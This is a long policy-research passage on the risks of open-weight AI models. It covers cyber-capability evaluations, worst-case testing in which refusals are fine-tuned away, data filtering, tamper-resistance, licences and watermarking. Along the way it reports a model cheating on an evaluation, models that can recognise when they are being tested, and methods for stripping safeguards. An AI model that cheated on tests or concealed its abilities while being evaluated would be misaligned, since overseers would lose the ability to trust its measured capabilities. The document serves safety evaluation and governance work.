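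The first test used 70 tasks, each involving a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

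The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even at release.

AISI estimated that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

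The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the network attack used 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. Refusals hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro sometimes declined a task.

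AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results from the narrow tasks because it comes from only a few simulated networks. These networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. The results cover only cyber skills, and a model's lag in biology could be quite different.

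AISI also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that April. By December an open model had nearly done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's own index of cyber skills to compare the best open model with earlier closed ones.

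Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed ones and still fall further behind in ability if closed models are improving faster. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The first release of weights at Astra's level would add far more capability than another release at the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

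### Who would misuse the model

AISI's tests help estimate the change in success rate, but an analyst also has to decide which attackers to consider. Developers describe attackers very differently. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers in April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe their attackers at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control after release. If two developers have different attackers in mind, their estimates of marginal risk start from different baselines and nobody can usefully compare them.

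Zhang's remedy is a taxonomy that describes an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. It began as a master's project at Tsinghua University and appeared publicly in August 2026. Developers would fill in an attacker profile before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an ordinary interface | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
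| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has an intuitive mastery of the subject |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities built for the purpose |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

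Zhang gives two examples. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The other is a gang of five criminals with at least $50,000 and rented equipment, who want to be paid within a week and know little about their targets. The researcher already has the textbook knowledge but might want help with planning, so testers should set planning tasks and recruit people with real expertise. The gang needs facts about its targets, so testers should check how much faster a model makes it to find them. Calling both "moderately capable" in a policy would hide this difference.

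Zhang's own examples show that the tiers leave room for judgement. Zhang places the researcher in the tier for people who run their own models, even though the researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The taxonomy describes what attackers could do, but not how many there are or how likely they are to try. Those are the first two terms of the formula, so a developer would have to find them elsewhere.

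### The cost of running a large model

Many people who can download a model cannot afford to run it. Nathan Lambert made this argument in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), written the week Anthropic announced Mythos. He guessed that running a model of that size would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day. On that estimate, an open version would strengthen the best attackers but would not give a devastating weapon to every teenager with an internet connection.

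Zhang's evidence on the cost of plots supports this argument for small terrorist cells. In a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000, which would pay for five days on Lambert's estimate. The argument is weaker for criminals who expect to make a profit, and weaker still if a hosting company runs the model, because the company can spread the cost of the chips over many customers and charge each of them only for what they use. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful simulated attack. That price would deter very few attackers. The remaining obstacle would be the hosting company, which can see what its customers are running and might agree to watch for abuse.

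Lambert acknowledged that nobody outside Anthropic knew how large Mythos was, how much specialist knowledge had gone into its training, or how much vulnerable software defenders could repair before an open equivalent arrived. Lambert also accepted that cyberattacks might be the point at which publishing weights becomes "morally grey", but opposed a general ban on open models.

### When small increases add up

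The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases compound. If ten successive releases each raise risk by 5% over the level before, the total rises by about 63%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy for a developer to judge an open-weight release only against its own previous one.

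The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by splitting its progress into smaller steps without slowing down. It also says that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, together they add 10%. A limit on how fast risk may rise would address the first problem, but the post's author had not seen anyone propose one.

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a release with the world before modern AI, such as in 2023, and comparing it with the most dangerous models already available. Measured against 2023, the tenth release in the example would show the full 63% increase. Developers have not consistently said which baseline they use. They should also report increases in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*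 points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A fixed baseline does not help much with catastrophes that have rarely or never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review. This is feasible for ransomware attacks, which are frequent, but the paper acknowledges that no such baseline exists for people losing control of AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups each have a 1% chance per year of attempting an attack that would kill a million people. A model that raises their chance of success by one percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. An increase of a hundredth of a point adds ten, but no trial could distinguish between the two increases.

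Williams and colleagues criticise comparisons with competitors but still think marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Testers can compare people who have a model with people who don't, even if nobody knows how likely an attack is. But this only measures a change in performance on a test. Estimating the number of deaths from that change still requires quantities that nobody knows, such as the likelihood of an attack.

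A model judged in isolation might fail a safety test because it correctly explains how a dangerous virus spreads, even though Wikipedia explains the same thing. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool without stopping any attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defends judging models by their marginal risk instead, on the grounds that restrictions should be proportionate to the danger. But it adds that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate, so that small increases cannot accumulate unnoticed.

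Few such limits exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had defined their risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify, and all scored below 25%. A limit on total risk would also require someone to add up the risk from every company's models. If the total reached the limit, blocking the next release might achieve nothing, since equally dangerous weights would already be public. The first release caused all the damage in the worked example. A limit is therefore most useful before anyone publishes weights at a new level of capability, and a developer that would be first to do so cannot justify its release by citing an equivalent open model.

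## Testing downloadable models in their most dangerous form

Any estimate of added risk starts with a measurement of what the new model can do. For an open model, a test of the version as shipped gives only a lower bound on the danger, because anyone can retrain it:

**worst-case capability = the highest score that any feasible modification of the model can reach**

An attacker can use a downloadable model unchanged or modify it, so its worst-case score on a test of dangerous skills cannot be lower than its score as released, and may be far higher. A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill, or that it has the skill and refuses to use it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure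 the safeguard that an attacker would remove first.

In a worst-case test, the developer modifies a private copy of the model before release, as an attacker would. The developer trains the copy to stop refusing harmful requests, and may also train it to be better at the dangerous subject and give it tools such as a web browser. The developer then runs the usual tests on the modified copy. The results are still a lower bound on what an attacker could do with the model, because the testers try only some of the possible modifications, but the modified copy is much closer than the original to what a determined attacker would have.

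### Why refusals hide more in larger models

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "safety gap" as the difference between a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. The paper estimates dangerous capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on test questions about a dangerous subject by the rate at which it complies with harmful requests.

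Suppose a small model answers 40% of the questions correctly, a large one answers 70%, and both comply with 10% of harmful requests. Their effective dangerous capability is 4% and 7%, which looks like a trivial difference. If someone then trains the refusals away so that both models comply 95% of the time, the figures become 38% and 66.5%, a rise of 34 points for the small model and almost 60 for the large one. The large model's figure rises more because its refusals, though just as reliable, had been blocking access to more knowledge.

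Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. For the Llama models, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples was enough to expose the gap. The gap widened as the models grew, so tests of shipped models are likely to become more misleading as open models improve. The measure is limited because accuracy on test questions is a rough proxy for the ability to do harm, and because attackers can do more than remove refusals.

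### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a fuller test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

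Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain one. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to simulate the attack. They first made a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and was otherwise about as capable as before. Then they trained one version to perform as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to do so in cybersecurity.

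They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what attackers might get out of a closed model by tricking it.

| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
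|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

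The shipped model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human experts' score. The retrained model still fell short of the experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

Retraining improved the model's cybersecurity skills much less. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching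 published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals changed nothing. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early.

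OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and their assessment contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further biology tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also gave feedback, as did the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, but OpenAI made the judgement about the risk.

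OpenAI did not have the capacity to retrain the rival open models as well, so it compared the worst case of gpt-oss with the ordinary performance of the others. That made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more credible.

### How the conclusion has aged

The judgement about gpt-oss itself still looks reasonable. Other open models have since overtaken it, so an attacker today would probably download a different one.

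In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, but that reassurance did not last. Thirteen months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that small increases from successive releases could add up.

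Some developers still rely heavily on comparisons with other open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, reserves its Limited rating for models that do not materially expand the cyber threat "relative to comparable open-weight models", and places Beam in line with such models. The same wording would have set a much stricter standard in August 2025, when the open models available for comparison were weaker.

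### Few developers run such tests

OpenAI's study gave other developers a method to copy. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" criteria, PE1 to PE4, and use them to review the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, one met all four criteria and most met none.

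Stephen Casper, one of the report's four authors, also led the earlier paper on open technical problems, in which he and his colleagues argued that developers must test models after tampering (fine-tuning or other changes to the weights) to evaluate the real risks of releasing them.

Cost explains part of the shortfall. Few developers have OpenAI's training methods or could spend millions of dollars attacking their own model. But they can do a more limited test by removing the model's refusals, which is far cheaper than teaching it new skills. Dombrowski and colleagues published their toolkit so that others could measure the effect. A developer that skips even this test has little evidence about what its model can do for people who remove the refusals themselves.

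### What testers found in GLM-5.2

When developers do not publish worst-case tests, outsiders have to assess the models themselves. The most thorough public assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Its cyber skills were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which AISI also found when measuring the gap between open and closed models.

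CAISI used two main cyber tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit for each. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
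| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these tests, CAISI switched off the outer filters on the closed models, so the scores compare capability rather than safeguards. It tested safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

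The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

SaferAI counted no refusals, while CAISI found that the model refused most malicious requests. The difference probably comes from how the tasks were worded. CAISI wrote its 30 requests so that the bad intent was obvious, but a competent attacker would leave that out, and the model refused none of CAISI's own exploit-building tasks. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how openly testers assume attackers will state their intent.

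CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals trained away, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. The omission probably matters more in biology, where the model still refused some questions, than in exploit-building, where there were no refusals to remove. CAISI also did not measure how much an attacker could improve the model in either field with further training, which was the other half of OpenAI's study.

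### What these tests cannot show

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with better training methods than most criminals have, but some attackers could do more. A government could spend more than a few million dollars, and it might have better data, since OpenAI's training set contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The team also did not try putting back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so even tamper-resistant training can only make removing them harder. But an attacker with a government's resources might be able to build a comparable model without the download, in which case the download adds less.

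Tools will also improve after the test. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a basic set-up with a browser or a terminal. They cite earlier work in which models performed better with more elaborate software that keeps track of a long task and hands parts of it to other copies of the model. Better software might also fix many of the failures they saw in cybersecurity, such as poor time management and giving up early, without any change to the weights. People who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can combine it with whatever tools exist in 2027.

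Reassuring results about open models can become outdated within months. In July 2026, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. By November, Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed as well on AISI's simulated networks as a leading closed model from June.

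A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of such recognition in several families of open models, including gpt-oss. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect whether a model registered that it was being evaluated. The signal followed a power law, so each doubling in model size strengthened it by about the same factor. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but does not show that they use it to hide their abilities. Worst-case training may offer some protection, because it rewards success and a model that holds back would lose reward, but it may not remove the problem in the largest models.

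Scores can also overstate a model's skills if it cheats and evaluators check only whether its answers are correct. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its cybersecurity challenges and saw no cheating by gpt-oss. In a later evaluation, however, GLM-5.3 reached some correct answers by cheating, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

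Even an accurate score measures performance on a substitute for the real harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests consisted of harmless questions about steps where an attacker might get stuck, and answering them is not the same as doing the laboratory work. AISI's simulated networks are also only a substitute for a real company's, and they have no active defenders. Counting only passes can also understate a model's abilities. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular ran the model on its own machines and found that it did best on short, self-contained tasks. In some challenges that it failed overall, the model still made progress that a human attacker could build on, such as gaining access to an internal network.

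Because of these limits, a worst-case test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang, who quotes him, adds that even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If the model does turn out to provide such help, Anthropic can still tighten its filters, which the developer of an open model could not do.

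Defenders can use the same skills as attackers, so a high score is not enough to decide whether to release a model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web reports his argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

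## Safeguards that still work once weights are public

Once weights are public, developers can no longer ban abusive users, monitor requests, enforce filters or push updates. They can still publish filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done so. These filters help honest businesses avoid accidents, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

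Once a model's weights are public, safeguards have to be in the model itself or in the world around it, and both kinds are immature. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models: three about training data, three about training that resists tampering, four about testing, three about partial forms of release and three about tracing models after release. They also checked the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded model families of 2025. They found mentions of curating data for safety in six, mostly in a paragraph or less, and no mention of tamper-resistant training or any way to trace copies in any of the ten, although developers may do more than they report.

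### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the developer removes hazardous text before training, the attacker has to teach the model the subject. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* named this data curation and an audit with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open weights.

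The most thorough public test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), came out the same month. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and flagged any document with at least two of them. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. A lighter version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

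The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with public multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological threats. The questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. After the researchers removed the guessable questions and stopped the models from comparing the options, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

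The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. For comparison, the team protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

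| What someone does to the model | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it on threat-related papers | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Resists less than a tenth as long |
| Fine-tunes it on harmless text | Stays ignorant | Soon recovers the knowledge |
| Supplies a text containing the answer | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the text | Answers well | Answers well |

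The main gap in filtering, shown in the third row, is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if a user supplies it by pasting in a paper or connecting a search tool. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall, but no model withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

It is unclear how much this gap matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. A model can read far more documents than a person can, but one that lacks knowledge of a field might search badly, since human novices search less well than experts in their field. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

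The computing needed for 10,000 steps isn't a high barrier either, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part may be finding good material to train on. The question set and its accompanying collection of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The difficulty and expense could stop a lone attacker, but a well-funded group could pay for the work.

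Filtering also works better for some harms than for others. Models trained on less toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can learn from almost any text. Even for facts, success seems to depend on how the filtering is done, since Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Teaching models false information about biological threats did not help either, and often raised their scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them to recognise the subject.

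Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and lost only a little of its ability in biology. Restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as restoring that of a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

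Rathi and Radford found that filtering helped a model learn which questions to refuse, despite the worry that an ignorant model wouldn't recognise them. After refusal training, the model with tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. Filtering also became more effective as the models got larger. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to recover what they had missed, and even the largest was far smaller than frontier models.

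Both experiments removed a subject that a general-purpose model can largely do without. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity, because a model learns to attack software largely from the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open question about filtering. Filtering is the best-supported safeguard for open weights, but it has the least evidence behind it in cybersecurity, where AISI's tests have recently found rapid progress.

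### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to harden a model that has already learned something dangerous. In tamper-resistant training, they typically simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the model to make the attack less effective. In unlearning, they train the model to lose its knowledge of a subject, for example by disrupting its internal response to text about it. If either method worked, it would be cheaper than training a new model on filtered data.

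So far these defences have performed poorly. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, under the same conditions. For every model, at least one form of tampering made it much more willing to answer harmful requests while leaving its general ability largely intact.

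Inventors' and outsiders' results differ partly because researchers test these defences with different attacks and measures, and a defence that stops one attack may fail against another. More fundamentally, Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning may hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, so a little further training, even on unrelated material, can bring it back.

Casper and colleagues found that defences able to survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks, or building in resistance during pretraining, but accept there may be fundamental limits to what anyone can remove after pretraining. These methods may be worth adding as an extra layer, but they are a weak reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without them.

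### Withholding one part of a model

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers with a good use for it. A developer could avoid this by concentrating a dangerous capability in a separate module during pretraining, then publishing the model without that module. Tse and colleagues cite *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, as a recent attempt, but add that nobody has yet shown the approach to work beyond a small scale.

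An earlier technique, gradient routing, uses a similar idea. During training, it steers what the model learns from labelled text into a chosen part of the network. Rathi and Radford explain that this could, in principle, cope with imperfect labels. Once that part has begun to specialise, it may also absorb what the model learns from related passages that the labels missed, whereas an ordinary filter lets those passages through.

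Developers would still need to test the published part against tampering. It might contain some knowledge of the withheld subject, or an attacker might be able to rebuild the missing module with modest fine-tuning. Capabilities that draw on mostly the same knowledge and skills, such as finding and fixing software flaws, could also be hard to separate into modules, for the same reason they are hard to filter.

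### Licences, and how their restrictions disappear

Developers can also set legal conditions on what people do with the weights. Responsible AI Licenses, which BigScience used for BLOOM, let people use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses. Anyone who passes on a modified version must generally keep those restrictions. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma have their own restrictive terms. Criminals will ignore these terms, so licences mainly influence companies and others with something to lose.

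Even people who want to comply may be unable to find the terms. For *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined 2.14 million model repositories that were public on Hugging Face in October 2025. They traced over a million links between models and the models derived from them, for example by fine-tuning, compression or merging. They then followed nearly 134,000 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, for up to ten generations.

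The share of descendants with visible restrictions fell by half every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about an eighth of the original share remains after four generations. This happens because fine-tuning a model copies most of its abilities automatically, but its licence carries over only if the next developer restates it. Some developers also replace the licence with one that lacks the required restrictions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists this among the conflicts to check for.

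Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public information which restrictions still applied. After one generation, an outsider could do so for 38% of models. The figure recovered somewhat over the next few generations, then dropped to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because by then the information is missing or ambiguous for more than 80% of models. Restrictions may still be legally binding even when the public record doesn't show them clearly.

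Openness alone does not explain the loss of restrictions. Xu and colleagues also followed strict licences through PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, where packages list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form. Restrictions weakened over the first two steps there too, but then roughly levelled off. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports recording a model's ancestry automatically.

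The researchers then simulated rules that Hugging Face might impose. When models with no stated licence had to inherit one from their ancestors, the horizon did not move until the rule covered at least half of them. Many such models have no ancestor with a clear licence to inherit. A rule that required every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, did better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 generations when it covered half the unlabelled models and to almost 20 when it covered three-quarters.

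Better labels would help companies that want to follow the rules and give platforms clearer grounds for removing a model, but they would not show whether the model is dangerous. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper based on 500 model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models), recommends that developers combine a card explaining the risks, an acceptable use policy and a licence. It acknowledges that these documents also need enforcement and technical means of detecting misuse.

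### Platforms and providers of computing power

Enforcement falls mostly to companies between the developer and the user. Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope distribute weights, and they can refuse a model, take it down or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends halting downloads of a model found to be dangerous to slow its spread. It also suggests that developers offer a safer replacement so that people have less reason to keep using the old one.

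Platforms first have to know which models to remove. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as one of their 16 problems, since tampering tests are expensive and new uploads arrive constantly. Models whose descriptions advertise a harmful purpose are easier to find. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, makes hosting services responsible for moderating models tailored to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Under the same guidance, the original developer should screen the training data, and application makers should add detection and a way for users to report abuse.

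Hosting companies that also run models for their customers can check identities and monitor use much as a closed developer does. Tse and colleagues see identity checks and monitoring, by the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them, as the main controls left after release. These checks would be most useful for very large models, which few people can run on their own equipment. They don't apply to someone who runs a small model on a laptop, and people who want to use a large model may look for a less strict provider.

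*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for putting controls in the hardware itself. Weights spread like encryption software, which governments have struggled to contain, but chips are physical objects that governments can inspect. Whoever controls the chips could also use them for censorship, so the paper proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a restriction, along with public logs, independent audits and powers that expire unless renewed. It warns that time to build such a system is running out as open models become easier to run. It also recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate legal responsibility for foreseeable harm.

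### Tracing copies and watching for misuse

To help investigators trace where a harmful model came from, a developer can plant a watermark or fingerprint in the weights it releases, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint statistical pattern in the weights themselves. Investigators can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. The UK AI Security Institute likens such methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort.

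Another kind of watermark marks the text or images a model produces. If software adds the mark as the model runs, a user who has the weights can switch it off. A mark built into the weights is harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging can still make it undetectable. They add that nobody has yet designed such a mark for settings where people routinely make several of these changes in sequence.

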